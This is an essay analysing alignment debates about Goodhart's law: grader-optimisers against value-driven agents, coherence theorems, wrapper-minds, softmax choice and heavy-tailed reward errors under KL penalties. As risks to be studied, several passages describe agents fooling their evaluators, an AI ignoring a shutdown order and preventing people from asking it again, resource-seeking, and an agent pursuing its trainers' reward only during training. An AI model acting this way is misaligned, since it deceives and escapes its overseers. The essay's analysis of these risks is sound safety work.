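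### Is there a definition?

The program surprised the alignment researcher Rohin Shah because it looked to him like an ordinary planner of the kind Turner was warning against. Its generator and loop seemed to exist only to find plans that the diamond shard would score highly. He asked what would have to change to make it a grader-optimiser.

Turner's first answer was to replace the diamond shard with a shard for the diamond shard's own output. Shah pointed out that this was a small change. The planner now uses the agent's world model to predict a diamond-grader's output instead of how many diamonds a plan will lead to, but the search is the same and equally strong. In both cases, the planner is safe only if some part of it detects when a plan would fool an evaluator, and a good grader might detect this too.

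Turner replied that he should have changed the generator as well, because an agent gets its ideas from its history. A campaigner for animal welfare and a businessman think of different plans, as well as ranking plans differently. An agent rewarded in training for getting high outputs from a grader would have learned a great deal about the grader and would readily think of studying how it works, whereas an agent rewarded for diamonds would seldom think of that.

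This seems right, but it changes the argument. As Shah said, the safety of the value-driven agent now depends on which events in training shaped it, whereas Turner's argument had been about how such an agent is motivated once it exists. Turner admitted that he was still "somewhat confused about the exact" distinction he wanted to draw and had relied on examples. Shah did not think Turner had given him the definition he needed, which would cover several proposals for training AI with human evaluators, exclude Turner's own program, and explain why only the proposals it covered were likely to end in disaster.

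Turner then tried to set down how difficult each of them considered the two approaches. The ratings are his guesses at both positions.

| | Agent that aims at a grader's score | Agent that acts on values |
|---|---|---|
| Giving the agent the intended motivation | Turner: very, very hard. Shah: hard | Turner: moderate to hard. Shah: hard |
| Getting good results once it has that motivation | Turner: extremely hard. Shah: very hard | Turner: hard. Shah: hard |

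### Failing by whose standards?

An agent that values diamonds may choose a plan that turns out to produce very few. It has then failed by its own standards, and reflection gives it a reason to avoid such plans. But suppose the agent actually learned to value "pretty, transparent rocks" and fills the universe with quartz. It has failed by our standards but succeeded by its own, so it has no reason to regret the outcome, and more reflection will only make it better at producing quartz.

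Yudkowsky's version of the Goodhart argument was about failure by our standards, since V stood for what people want. Turner's point about reflection applies to failure by the agent's own standards, so it would answer Yudkowsky's argument only if training had already given the agent the right values, or values close enough to them.

Shah pressed this objection hardest. He argued that anything an AI does will be the result of strong selection, whatever goes on inside it, so the selection needs to favour good outcomes. He thought Turner had described at length the worry that a grader-optimiser will trick its evaluator, but had ignored the worry that an agent that acts on values has learned the wrong ones. He asked why the mother should end up with value-child rather than an "almost-value-child" who values doing things that are difficult, enrols in harder and harder courses, and gets worse and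 worse marks.

Turner replied that values don't have to be exactly right. He imagined two people who are fanatical about diamonds, one preferring pink diamonds and the other white. If both became superintelligent, both would make diamonds. An AI that cared about *evaluations* of diamonds would not make them, even though all three differ somewhat from a pure diamond-lover. He also pointed out that people don't need a perfect value to love their mother for more than an hour.

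Shah agreed that removing one of a thousand little rules would probably do no harm, but he worried about rules that favour the wrong thing. As in Wentworth's fake-diamond example, a trainer who rewards the robot for a picture of a diamond may leave it with a shard that favours pictures, and the robot would then pursue pictures with all its intelligence. His quartz example doesn't require any mistake by the trainer, because thoughts about pretty, transparent rocks did lead the robot to diamonds during training.

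So the conflict has moved from planning to training. No part of value-child is trying to fool another part while he plans, but the trainer is still trying to get his values right, and he will pursue any that she gets wrong. Another commenter remarked that Turner's picture looks free of conflict only if one forgets that the programmer exists.

#### Two ways to fail or one

A commenter who sided with Turner answered that optimising for a grader is riskier than acting on values. For a grader-optimiser to be safe, the agent must learn to care about the grader's evaluation, and the grader must be impossible to fool. An agent that acts on values only has to learn to care about diamonds. If it does, nobody has to build a perfect diamond-detector, because the agent itself has to work out what really leads to diamonds.

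Shah replied that two requirements are not always worse than one. If each of two steps has a 90% chance of success, both will succeed 81% of the time, which is better than a single step with a 60% chance. He also saw an advantage in consulting a grader. Training an agent to value diamonds requires knowing during training that diamonds are the right goal. A grader can instead represent uncertainty about whether diamonds or sapphires are better, and give the highest score to a plan that would help resolve it.

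Turner's defender argued that an agent with slightly wrong values has no wish to make them *more* wrong. It doesn't look for plans that are good by its standards and bad by ours, and is just as happy with plans that are good by both. Shah rewrote this passage to be about a grader-optimiser, and it was equally true. A grader-optimiser doesn't seek errors for their own sake either. It would be indifferent between a plan to make real diamonds and a plan to fool the grader if both had the same score. It ends up with the deceptive plan only because that plan scores higher.

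I think Shah wins this exchange.

Whether an agent is "looking for errors" depends on whose standards count as correct, and this is true whether the agent has a wrong value or a wrong grader. Turner's contrast then reduces to a difference in the likely size of the errors. A model of somebody's ratings may contain errors as extreme as the blackboard scribbles, while a value learned from real diamonds may be wrong in less extreme ways, though neither side offered any measurements.

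Turner also argued that if his child likes mocha and he likes latte, the child is obviously not searching for plans that score well by the child's values and badly by his own. But the child can have a mocha without taking away Turner's latte. Turner granted that an AI that wants paperclips, in a world where people want love, would keep choosing plans that are terrible by human standards. He attributed this to instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with very different goals to seek the same means, such as resources and power, and he didn't want to call it Goodhart's law. This is partly a dispute about a name, and a different name would do little to reassure people who fear that a powerful agent will pursue a slightly wrong U at the expense of V.

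### Shards that fail together

In the comments that prompted Turner's remark, Wentworth objected to the ensemble of shards because imperfect proxies tend to fail in the same situations. Suppose an agent has three shards, and each mistakes a certain kind of fake for a diamond one time in ten. If their mistakes are independent, all three will accept the same fake only once in 1,000 times. But if all three learned from the same trainers, who could not recognise that fake, they may make the same mistakes and all accept it one time in ten. Adding another hundred shards taught by the same trainers would not lower that rate.

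He considered two ways in which shards might combine. If each shard could veto plans, a single accurate shard would be enough to stop a bad plan. Wentworth thought this would require the shards to be rather intelligent, and Turner didn't expect it to happen either. If the shards vote instead, the outcome depends on their weights. Wentworth expected training to increase a shard's weight exponentially with the number of bits it predicts correctly. On that assumption, a shard that predicts ten more bits correctly because it also fits the trainers' mistakes would end up with about 1,000 times the weight of an honest one.

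Turner doubted the assumption. He said that the robot's training rewards actions and doesn't score predictions, and that human values don't seem to develop in this way. He asked for an example of an exploiting shard that a network could learn early, and gave his own example to show why he didn't expect a flawed shard to lead to disaster.

In this example, the part of the network that recognises diamonds has a strange defect. It responds very strongly to plans that would arrange bacteria in the shape of a diamond on the third Tuesday of the year. By the end of training, the AI knows about this defect in general terms. It knows that if it thought through a plan to grow the bacteria, it would want to carry the plan out. But it predicts that the plan would produce no diamonds, so it doesn't think it through.

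This is a good answer to a freak defect that the agent knows about, but it doesn't answer Wentworth. To see that the bacteria are a mistake, the agent has to use some other part of its understanding of diamonds that doesn't share the defect. If the trainers' errors have given every part the same defect, the agent can't recognise the fake. It will predict, correctly by its own concept, that the plan leads to plenty of "diamonds". Turner also acknowledged that he had no general rule for which high-scoring plans an agent would refuse to think through, though he thought finding one was feasible.

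### Errors the agent does not foresee

An agent with good values can also make a fatal mistake by its own standards. The commenter tailcalled imagined value-child reading some popular neuroscience and learning that distraction has causes in the brain and that surgeons can operate on brains. He concludes that he gets distracted partly because he hasn't had surgery to make him more hard-working, so he asks a friend to operate and dies as a result.

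Turner accepted the example. He replied that value-child can overrate a plan and act on it without trying to find plans that he overrates. That is true, but it doesn't protect value-child, who considered one bad idea and didn't suspect it was bad. Reflection protects an agent from errors it can predict, at least in outline. The remaining risk depends on how well the agent knows itself and how often the errors it can't foresee are deadly.

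Turner described a further source of error inside the agent, commonly called motivated reasoning. A shard that favours luxury goods might propose buying a golden laptop and emphasise that the purchase would stimulate the economy and so help people, which would win the support of the altruistic shard. Here one part of a mind optimises against another without any grader-optimiser, which is in tension with Turner's claim that values are not optimised against. He expected motivated reasoning to disappear once an agent became smart enough for its shards to reach an agreement.

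Another puzzle is what an agent could use to disagree with its own evaluator when the evaluator gives a plan the top score. Vivek Hebbar, another participant in the discussion, proposed that the agent cares about an ideal utility function, U<sub>ideal</sub>, which it can't compute, and that its actual evaluator, Eval, is a rough attempt to estimate U<sub>ideal</sub>. Hebbar then supposes that the agent considers the plan "search very widely and do whatever Eval scores highest."

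The agent also has to use Eval to score the plan to search widely. Eval takes into account that it is a rough estimate, so some plans must score very highly on Eval and badly on U<sub>ideal</sub>, and that a wide search would find them. It therefore gives the plan a low score, and the agent doesn't carry out the search. For the same reason, the agent would want to replace Eval with a better estimator, since the replacement would lead to outcomes closer to the ideal, as judged by its current Eval.

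Hebbar's account makes good sense of an agent that distrusts itself, using an explicit evaluator and a utility function, both of which Turner wanted to do without. It shows that an agent can have both and still refuse to be an argmax planner. The alignment researcher Wei Dai questioned in what sense he had been trying to approximate an ideal utility function, since he had no specification of his own that he would trust and had never heard of the idea for most of his life. Turner rejected the ideal altogether. In his view, a person does not have a sophisticated utility function that their crude shards are trying to estimate. It is "shards all the way down", he wrote, and the shards can object to a foolish search because they predict that it won't lead to candy, or diamonds, or whatever they favour.

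Either account works for an agent that makes mistakes by its own standards, but they don't help if the ideal, or the shards, differ from what people want. Eval would then become a better and better estimate of the wrong thing.

### People as evidence

Turner's main evidence that such agents are possible is that people exist. He put this most directly in an August 2022 dialogue with an imaginary Yudkowsky. Turner cares about his brother, though surely in some imperfect way. If imperfect values always led to disaster under enough optimisation, a vastly more intelligent Turner would create a future that his brother would hate. Turner didn't believe this, and when he imagined being offered an "improvement" that would make him betray his brother, he found that he would turn it down. The imaginary Yudkowsky replied that people's affection for relatives had evolved over a very long time. Turner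 answered that this explains where the mechanism came from, but not why it is immune to Goodhart's curse.

The dialogue shows that a being can care about another's good without a perfect definition of it, but not what happens under more optimisation pressure than any human has exerted. Introspection is a poor guide to how a superintelligent version of oneself would behave. Turner allowed in a footnote that he might have underestimated how hard it is for people to become more intelligent and keep their values.

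Dai drew the opposite lesson from human beings, who are reflective and consider only a few plans at a time but still fall for scams, join cults and invent murderous ideologies. Turner replied that in most such cases someone else is working to deceive the victim. Dai thought many mad religions and philosophies come from people honestly trying to answer hard questions. Turner said this made him think dangerous ideas were more common than he had supposed, but he didn't consider it important to his original point about grader-optimisers.

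Dai also asked how much searching a useful AI would have to do. To be as capable as a human society, it might have to search as much as the whole society does, and societies come across dangerous ideas quite regularly. Turner said that he usually considers at most three plans, and choosing the best of three is about 1.6 bits of optimisation pressure. But eight billion people who each consider three plans a day consider about 9 trillion plans a year, and choosing the best-looking of them all would be 43 bits. No society chooses in such a centralised way, so this figure is a crude upper limit. It does suggest that an agent that considers only a few plans per decision can still try out a very large number of ideas over many decisions and many copies.

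Turner had foreseen part of this objection. In an imagined exchange with another critic, he raised the worry that getting smarter means considering more options, which would bring the curse back. He answered that an agent that cares about diamonds won't want to become "smart" in a way that makes it delude itself, because that would lead to fewer diamonds, so it will look for safer ways to improve. This gives the agent a motive to solve the problem but doesn't show that it has the ability, and the people in Dai's examples had the motive too.

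### Turner's later view

Turner has clarified the argument more than he has revised it. He first said that values don't have to be "perfect", then changed the word to "robust", meaning secure against an adversary searching for their flaws. The version on his website keeps the 95% estimate and has no retraction. He did add a warning to the dialogue about his brother, where he calls its presentation "somewhat confused" and says he now better understands where the problems arise.

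Turner later reread one of the posts and commented that he was still excited about it as "a nice medium-sized insight". He said it applied to people some of the time, and perhaps eventually to language models explicitly trained or prompted to act as agents.

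## Whether capable agents tend to become maximisers

Suppose Turner is right that trained agents, like people, act on many learned influences and don't try to maximise a score. The older Goodhart arguments could still apply to later systems if agents become more like maximisers as they become more capable. Turner's own diamond robot ends up with a single, stable utility function. The best-known reason to expect agents in general to develop this way is that an agent with inconsistent preferences needlessly gives up things it wants.

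### The price of going round in circles

Suppose an agent has a cup of tea. It prefers coffee to tea, cocoa to coffee, and tea to cocoa, and it will pay 10 cents to swap any drink for one it prefers. It pays a trader 10 cents to swap the tea for coffee, another 10 cents to swap the coffee for cocoa, and another 10 cents to swap the cocoa for the original tea. The agent now has the tea it started with and 30 cents less, and a thousand rounds would cost it $300.

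Philosophers call this a money pump. No utility function over the three drinks can describe the agent's preferences. Such a function would have to give coffee a higher number than tea, cocoa a higher number than coffee, and tea a higher number than cocoa, so tea's number would have to be higher than itself.

The coherence argument extends this lesson to all advanced agents. One strategy dominates another if it is better in at least one respect that the agent cares about and worse in none. Keeping the tea and the 30 cents dominates going round the circle. The argument then runs:

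1. Unless an agent's choices fit the maximising of expected utility, it is liable to follow a strategy that another available strategy dominates.
2. Sufficiently advanced agents will not follow such strategies.
3. So the choices of sufficiently advanced agents will fit the maximising of expected utility.

Expected utility is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If coffee has a utility of 6, tea 4 and nothing 0, a 50% chance of coffee and a 50% chance of nothing has an expected utility of 3, so an agent that maximises expected utility would choose the tea. People who use the argument often add that such an agent will probably gather resources and resist being shut down.

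### What the theorems assume

The philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), looked up the theorems that people cite for the first step and found that none of them proves it. The most famous is John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's. It concerns preferences over lotteries, which are sets of outcomes with a probability for each, and it has four axioms:

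- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if X is at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z. The tea drinker violates this.
- Independence: an agent that prefers coffee to tea also prefers a 50% chance of coffee to a 50% chance of tea, if the other 50% is the same in both lotteries.
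- Continuity: no outcome is infinitely better or worse than another. An agent that prefers $2 to $1, and $1 to death, will accept some tiny risk of death to get the $2.

An agent chooses as if it were maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy all four axioms. The theorem doesn't show that violating the axioms leads an agent to lose money. Money-pump arguments try to show this, but as Thornley points out, they are not theorems, because they depend on assumptions about what an agent will do when it can foresee the trades.

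Other results do involve losses. Suppose an agent is 60% confident that it will rain tomorrow and 60% confident that it won't. It would pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains, and another 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it stays dry. It has then spent $1.20 and will get back only $1 whatever the weather. This shows that the agent's degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability, but doesn't limit what the agent may want. The complete class theorem connects domination with expected utility more directly, but applies only to agents whose preferences are already complete and transitive.

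Thornley traces the first step of the coherence argument to a 2007 paper on self-improving AI, in which Steve Omohundro overlooked Completeness. In 2022 the philosopher Johan Gustafsson published a book with a money pump for each of the four axioms. His pumps for the three axioms other than Completeness assume Completeness, so his whole case depends on it.

### The egg and the album

An agent can choose between two options without preferring one or being indifferent between them, so the fact that it always chooses something doesn't show that its preferences are complete. Thornley tests for indifference by making one option slightly better. An agent that is indifferent between two pots of $10 will prefer either pot if a dollar is added to it. An agent that is undecided between a Fabergé egg and its lost wedding album may still be undecided if the egg comes with a dollar. Thornley calls this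 second case a preferential gap.

A trader can try to exploit the gap. The agent has the egg and a dollar, and the trader offers the album for both. The agent has no preference, so it may accept. The trader then offers only the egg for the album. If the agent accepts again, it has the egg back but has lost the dollar.

The agent can protect itself by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. It turned down the egg with the dollar, so it must refuse the egg alone. Refusing doesn't leave it worse off by its own standards, because it never preferred the egg to the album. Thornley argues that this rule protects against every money pump for Completeness. He also shows that it never makes the agent act against its preferences, provided its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can predict its own later choices.

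Some readers of Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* objected mainly to the title, since von Neumann and Morgenstern's result is obviously a coherence theorem on a looser definition. One commenter wanted a more compelling case against Completeness and against other ways of reaching the same conclusion. An embedded agent also seldom knows what offers are coming, so it may find that everything still available is worse than something it gave up. Thornley answers that such losses come from ignorance and reveal no fault in the agent's preferences. This seems right, because even a perfectly consistent agent can regret a trade it made without knowing what would come next.

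Incomplete preferences give little protection against Goodhart's law. Suppose an agent judges plans by two proxies for human happiness, how often people smile and how often they report being happy. It prefers one plan to another only if that plan is at least as good on both measures and better on one. If one plan brings more smiles and another brings better reports, the agent has no preference between them, which is called a preferential gap. But if a plan that really makes people happy scores 8 on both measures, and a plan to drug everybody scores 10 on both, the agent prefers to drug everybody. It has no single utility function, and nobody can drain its money through a series of trades, but it still does what Goodhart arguments predict. Wentworth made a similar point about shards, the separate learned drives within an agent, when they share a flaw.

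### A utility function for anything

Thornley disputes the step from avoiding losses to maximising expected utility. Five years earlier, Shah objected in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (2018) that the conclusion has almost no content even if it is true. Any behaviour maximises some utility function, as Turner also pointed out. AI Impacts explains in *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* that coherence therefore rules out no behaviour.

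Even the tea drinker is coherent if it cares about the whole history of its trades. It might value trading in a circle enough to pay 30 cents for it. The money pump reveals a mistake only if the agent cares about the drink and the money it has at the end.

*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts Shah's logic as technically sound but argues that he missed an important connection between coherence and goals. Grace (2021) also argued against him in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. By goal-directed behaviour she meant consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. One reader replied that a stronger case for coherence would not help, because if every agent already counts as a maximiser of expected utility, showing that AI will be one does not identify which agents have worrying goals.

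Another defender of the coherence argument appealed to training. If trainers grade an agent by later outcomes, a strategy that runs in circles will score badly, so training will remove it, along with any strange preference for circular histories. A critic accepted this as a good argument but pointed out that it has to show both that the agent cares about outcomes and that very competent agents that care about outcomes are dangerous. Coherence helps only with the second claim, so something else, such as the way people train AI, has to establish the first.

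This makes the argument depend mostly on an empirical claim about training rather than on a theorem. Shah has since said he thinks deep reinforcement learning, the training of neural networks by reward, is likely to produce strongly goal-directed systems, though he doesn't consider this beyond reasonable doubt. He also maintained that the ability to plan doesn't by itself give a system goals, since Google Maps finds good routes but has no tendency to acquire resources. His opponent in that discussion replied that Google Maps searches a map its engineers supplied, whereas a generally intelligent planner builds its own model of the world, and any good enough model will include the fact that resources are useful.

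### How much exploitation an AI has to avoid

In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023), the philosopher Adam Bales concluded that the coherence argument fails, but that we can learn from how it fails about how to model advanced AI.

AI systems may not have to become immune to every possible money pump. A pump works only if a trader knows the agent's preferences and keeps making offers, and the agent never learns. The tea drinker could refuse to pay for a drink it has already given up. It would then lose at most 20 cents, but would still have no consistent ranking of the three drinks. Removing an inconsistency takes effort, and an agent that rarely loses anything by it has little reason to make that effort.

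Yudkowsky's version of the argument is more cautious and partly escapes this objection. He claims that strong, general optimisation should remove those violations of coherence that are so easy to compute that people could predict them. We should therefore not expect to be able to point in advance to any particular inconsistency in an advanced AI. This allows the AI to have inconsistencies that nobody can find. Yudkowsky's claim is about how the AI will look to less intelligent observers, and it leaves open how the AI makes its choices. (Researchers can measure how coherent the choices of present language models are.)

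Even if a coherence argument succeeded completely, it would not show that capable agents become argmax planners. A shopper who ranks three cameras consistently is coherent, even if she ignores thousands of others. Her choices can also fit a utility function without her having one in her head. Coherence requires an agent's choices to fit together, but it doesn't determine how many options the agent examines, and Goodhart arguments depend heavily on that number.

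### Agents built around one goal

An agent could also become a maximiser if everything else in it came to serve a single goal. In 2022 the blogger nostalgebraist asked, in *Why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals*, why so many writers on alignment take this for granted. These writers imagine an AI with powerful general skills, such as working out what people are thinking or finding simple hypotheses that fit the evidence. A wrapper, or outer loop, directs all these skills towards one final goal. As nostalgebraist describes it, nothing the AI learns can change that goal. He later called such an agent a wrapper-mind.

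His main reason for doubt was that humans have no wrapper. Our goals change, we often welcome the change, and we still became far more capable than other apes. His example was someone who loves spaceships at eight, astronautical engineering at eighteen, and an abstract branch of physics at thirty. A wrapper-mind would learn everything the thirty-year-old knows but still use it to pursue the eight-year-old's idea of a spaceship.

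One reader answered him with a story about Alice, who turns into a werewolf at every full moon. Human Alice and werewolf Alice want very different things, so human Alice will try to chain the werewolf up or find a cure. Or the two might agree to become a single agent with a compromise goal, because otherwise they would waste resources undoing each other's work. An agent that regards a change of goals as a defeat therefore has a good reason to stabilise its goals. But the boy who loves spaceships would hardly see becoming a physicist as a defeat or want to prevent it.

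Other readers noted that an agent can be stable without being a maximiser. A satisficer, which stops looking once it finds something good enough, may stay one. They added that an unstable agent can still be dangerous, because even if its goals keep changing, money and power would be useful for most of them.

#### Turning habits into principles

Thane Ruthenis's *Value Formation* described how an agent might develop from a bundle of heuristics into a superintelligent optimiser. In a related discussion, Ruthenis imagined someone who has learned to flee from spiders and accepts a bet to sleep in a haunted house. This person never pictures the house in detail, so his fear doesn't affect the decision, and he wakes up with a spider on his nose. If he had noticed that he flees from spiders and concluded that he wants to avoid them, he could have made "no spiders" a condition of every plan. He would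 then have reasoned that abandoned houses have spiders and turned down the bet.

Explicit goals therefore let an agent act sensibly in situations unlike those that shaped its heuristics. Ruthenis expected a sufficiently intelligent agent to convert all its heuristics into explicit goals, combine them into a utility function and maximise that. He thought Goodhart's law would then apply again. For example, a kind person with separate inclinations not to kill, to cheer people up and to be a good friend might combine them into utilitarianism and go to well-meaning extremes that the original inclinations would never have led to.

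His critic replied that something must motivate the conversion, and the only candidates are the heuristics. If the man had no aversion to spiders, he would check the plan, see that it involved spiders, and carry on. The heuristics also influence how far the conversion goes. Someone who values time with his family is unlikely to spend several years away from them working out an exact formula for the value of family time. Another participant described moral philosophy in similar terms. Someone considering utilitarianism compares its verdicts with their existing values in familiar cases, and where the two clash, they amend, restrict or reject the theory.

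Ruthenis granted that most people behave like this, but he thought some already try to live by abstract conclusions, and that a superintelligence would find the conversion easy. But the resulting formula would itself be a proxy (U) for the agent's heuristics (V). An agent that kept its heuristics could notice when the formula ranked an action highly that they weighed against. It would lose that check if it gave the formula permanent control, so a reflective agent has some reason not to. The conversion argument makes it likely that capable agents will have explicit goals and plan for them across many situations, but it doesn't show that they will give up everything else that influences them.

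#### What varied training would build

Ruthenis offered another argument in *In defense of wrapper minds*. Suppose people train an agent to earn a reward, R, in environments so varied that no set of heuristics small enough to fit in its memory can cope with them all. Training would have to give the agent a way to generate new heuristics as it goes. The generator would need to overrule heuristics that had stopped working, and training would favour a generator that served R. The agent would then have something like a wrapper.

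A commenter objected that the generator might be just a tool that heuristics use. For example, the heuristic "in a strange place, work out how to get back to a familiar one" could call on the generator and then carry on as before. He added that a clever agent could want something quite different from R and pursue R only during training. He cited human evolution, which gave people a general ability to plan but didn't make them pursue what evolution selected for. He also suspected that the argument was circular, with training counting as varied enough only if it produces an agent that pursues R.

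By the end of the exchange, Ruthenis said he was ambivalent about the generator's structure and agreed that training would probably aim it at a proxy for R. He thereby conceded much of the case for a wrapper. But his remaining position still includes a capable planner that generates its own methods for pursuing a slightly wrong target, and Yudkowsky's argument assumes little more than that.

### Would maximisers win?

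Even if individual agents don't turn into maximisers, competition might eliminate agents that aren't maximisers. Wei Dai argued that an AI that doesn't use argmax "or do its best to approximate argmax" will lose a fair fight against one that does. His example was economic competition between AIs that start with equal abilities and resources.

Turner thought the opposite. An agent that searched every plan would spend effort attacking its own evaluations and more effort defending them, while an agent that avoided the dangerous searches could spend those resources on something useful.

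Which of them is right depends on how the errors are distributed. In Yudkowsky's bell-curve case, where the noise is as large as the real variation in V, the best-looking of ten candidates is worth about 1.1 on average and the best-looking of 1,000 about 2.3. A firm that considers a hundred times as many candidates gets about twice the value, so it will beat a less thorough rival as long as searching is cheap. In the example of ten actions with very uneven errors, a firm that always took the highest estimate would lose about $17 per decision, and a rival that did nothing would outlast it.

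Turner's reply is convincing against literal argmax, which no physical agent could run over a large set of plans anyway. But Dai had included agents that only approximate argmax, and competition could still favour wider searches until widening them further stops helping. Search isn't always essential. The designers of the Go program AlphaGo embedded a neural network in a procedure that looks ahead through possible moves, but nostalgebraist noted that the network also plays very well without it. The designers presumably added the procedure because the network plays even better with it, and a small advantage can be enough to win a contest.

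Turner's point about self-deception also covers only failures by the agent's own standards. A company's AI that aimed at profit might profit from misleading customers, and competition would not remove that AI unless customers or regulators made the deception expensive.

### Softening the choice

Another participant told Dai that useful AI won't use argmax, because predictions about the distant future are uncertain and an agent that takes the highest estimate mostly selects for noise. The participant suggested something closer to softmax, which chooses each option with probability proportional to e<sup>*u*/*T*</sup>, where *u* is the option's utility and *T* is the temperature. At very low temperatures, a softmax agent almost always takes the best option, and at very high ones it chooses almost evenly among the options.

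Dai asked which standard arguments would fail if softmax replaced argmax. He imagined a superintelligent AI that has a flawed utility function and ignores an order to shut down because staying on has a much higher expected utility. Suppose staying on has a utility of 10, shutting down has a utility of 0, and the temperature is 1. Softmax gives these options weights of e<sup>10</sup> (about 22,026) and e<sup>0</sup> (1). The AI stays on about 99.995% of the time, so the argument about shutdown hardly changes.

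The other participant replied that anyone who assumes a flawed utility function has already assumed failure. He also expected small flaws to matter less over long periods, because uncertainty about the future would lead planners to keep their options open whatever their utility function. He considered this good news. But an AI that keeps its options open has a reason to avoid being switched off, whatever its utility function, so his argument does little to answer Dai.

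Softmax makes far more difference when there are many options. In the table, the agent chooses among about a million plans at temperature 1, and every unlisted plan has a utility of 0. The overrated plans are bad plans that mistakenly score high on the agent's utility function.

| Overrated plans | Chance that argmax picks one | Chance that softmax picks one |
|---|---|---|
| One plan with a utility of 10 | 100% | About 2% |
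| One plan in every hundred, each with a utility of 10 | 100% | About 99.6% |
| One plan with a utility of 10 million | 100% | Almost 100% |

Softening the choice therefore means that an agent is no longer certain to find a single, moderately overrated plan among a vast number of ordinary ones. It will still tend to choose badly if overrated plans are common, or if one plan is overrated by enough to outweigh the number of alternatives. It will also tend to choose badly if it has the wrong goal, as in Dai's example, because the highest-scoring plans are then bad even if every estimate is correct.

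Sampling can also produce more ordinary results than a search for the top score. One commenter considered using GPT-3, an early language model, to write an essay of 600 tokens (words or parts of words) praising a company. He expected sampling to give a reasonable essay, and a search for the highest-scoring text to give the word "good" over and over again. A biased coin shows why the two can differ so much. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the single most likely sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, but almost every time someone tosses it 100 times, they will get somewhere near 60 heads.

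The temperature means little without a scale for the utilities. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't supply one, since multiplying every utility by ten leaves an agent's preferences unchanged. If staying on has a utility of 1 instead of 10, the AI at temperature 1 stays on only 73% of the time. So replacing argmax with softmax isn't enough to make an agent safely soft. Its designers also have to keep the differences in utility small compared with the temperature, including for plans they never thought of.

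Small probabilities also add up. If the AI in Dai's example made a fresh choice about shutting down 10,000 times, with the same utilities each time, it would have about a 36% chance of shutting down at least once. An AI that could foresee this and still preferred to stay on would have a reason to stop people from asking it to choose.

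## What the theorems require of the optimiser

The errors in the examples so far were invented to show that a wider search can help or hurt. Theorems can give exact conditions for each outcome, including how thorough an optimiser has to be before its search starts to hurt.

In Yudkowsky's bell-curve case, V and the error are independent and each has a standard deviation of 1. The table shows what an agent gets as it draws more plans at random and picks the one with the highest U.

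| Plans considered | Optimisation pressure | Average U of the chosen plan | Average V of the chosen plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.6 bits | 1.20 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 6.6 bits | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 1,000,000 | 20 bits | 6.88 | 3.44 |

Half of each winning score is error, so as the agent searches more plans, the true value it gets and the gap between that value and the score both grow. If the error were ten times as large as the variation in V, only 1/101 of a high score would be V. The best-looking of a million plans would then have an average true value of just 0.48, which is low for such a wide search but still better than picking at random.

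This last point holds for any distribution of errors, as long as the errors are independent of V. A plan with a higher V needs a smaller error in its favour to reach a given score, so it is at least as likely to be chosen as a plan with a lower V. The highest-scoring plan is therefore, on average, at least as good as a random one. The agent in the ten-action example did worse than random only because its errors depended on V and were much larger on the bad actions.

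### Errors with heavy tails

A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Wealth has a heavy tail, but human height has a light one, since nobody is ten times as tall as the average person.

Suppose the error follows a power law instead of a bell curve. The chance that it exceeds *x* is 1/*x*³ for any *x* above 1, so it exceeds 10 for one plan in a thousand and 100 for one plan in a million. Its standard deviation is 0.87, slightly less than that of the bell curve. Someone picks a plan at random from those with the highest U.

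| Plans kept | Average V with a bell-curve error | Average V with a power-law error |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Top 1% | 1.9 | 0.7 |
| Top 0.1% | 2.4 | 0.3 |
| Top one in a million | 3.5 | 0.03 |

At about three bits of pressure, the two errors do equally little harm. With the power-law error, V peaks when the person keeps slightly less than a tenth of the plans, then falls back towards 0, the average of all plans, as the person keeps fewer. No plan has a V near 100, so a plan can score 100 only with an error of almost 100, and a poor plan is nearly as likely as a good one to have such an error.

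In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved several results about an optimiser that keeps some top fraction of the candidates, ranked by U, as that fraction shrinks towards zero. They assume that the error is independent of V, except in one worst case.

If V lies between 0 and 1 and the error has an exponential distribution, average V rises at first and then stays level under stronger selection. With a power-law error, average V rises, falls sharply, and ends where it was before any selection. If V and the error both follow power laws, U becomes an almost perfect guide to V among the top candidates when V has the thicker tail, but U and V become negatively correlated there when the error does.

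The negative correlation arises because the average amount by which a power-law error exceeds a minimum grows in proportion to that minimum. Suppose candidates must score at least 100. A candidate with a V of 0 needs an error of at least 100, and one with a V of 1 needs an error of at least 99. The first error will on average exceed its minimum by slightly more than the second, so the candidate with the lower V ends up with a slightly higher score on average.

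El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this negative correlation a strong Goodhart effect, but the name overstates the harm. Although a higher score among the finalists tends to go with a lower V, the finalists as a group are still no worse on average than candidates chosen at random, because the error is independent of V.

These results require only a process that keeps high scorers, such as a person choosing among a language model's answers. The process doesn't have to be an argmax planner, or involve planning at all. But the amount of selection matters. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's numerical cases, both distributions were power laws and the error's standard deviation was 1/256 of V's. The strong effect appeared only after about 22 bits of selection, which means keeping about one candidate in four million.

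### Penalties for straying

Developers of language models usually add a safeguard. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a reward model learns to predict which answers people will prefer, and training then pushes the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. A penalty discourages the language model from moving far from its original behaviour. Training tries to maximise

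E[U] − β × KL,

where E[U] is the average score and β sets the strength of the penalty. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of log(new probability/old probability) over the new model's answers. An answer that the new model gives a hundred times as often as the old one has a log ratio of about 4.6, which counts in proportion to how often the new model gives it.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a penalty on KL divergence can fail completely if the scores have a heavy tail. In that case, policies can have arbitrarily high average scores while their KL divergence is arbitrarily close to zero.

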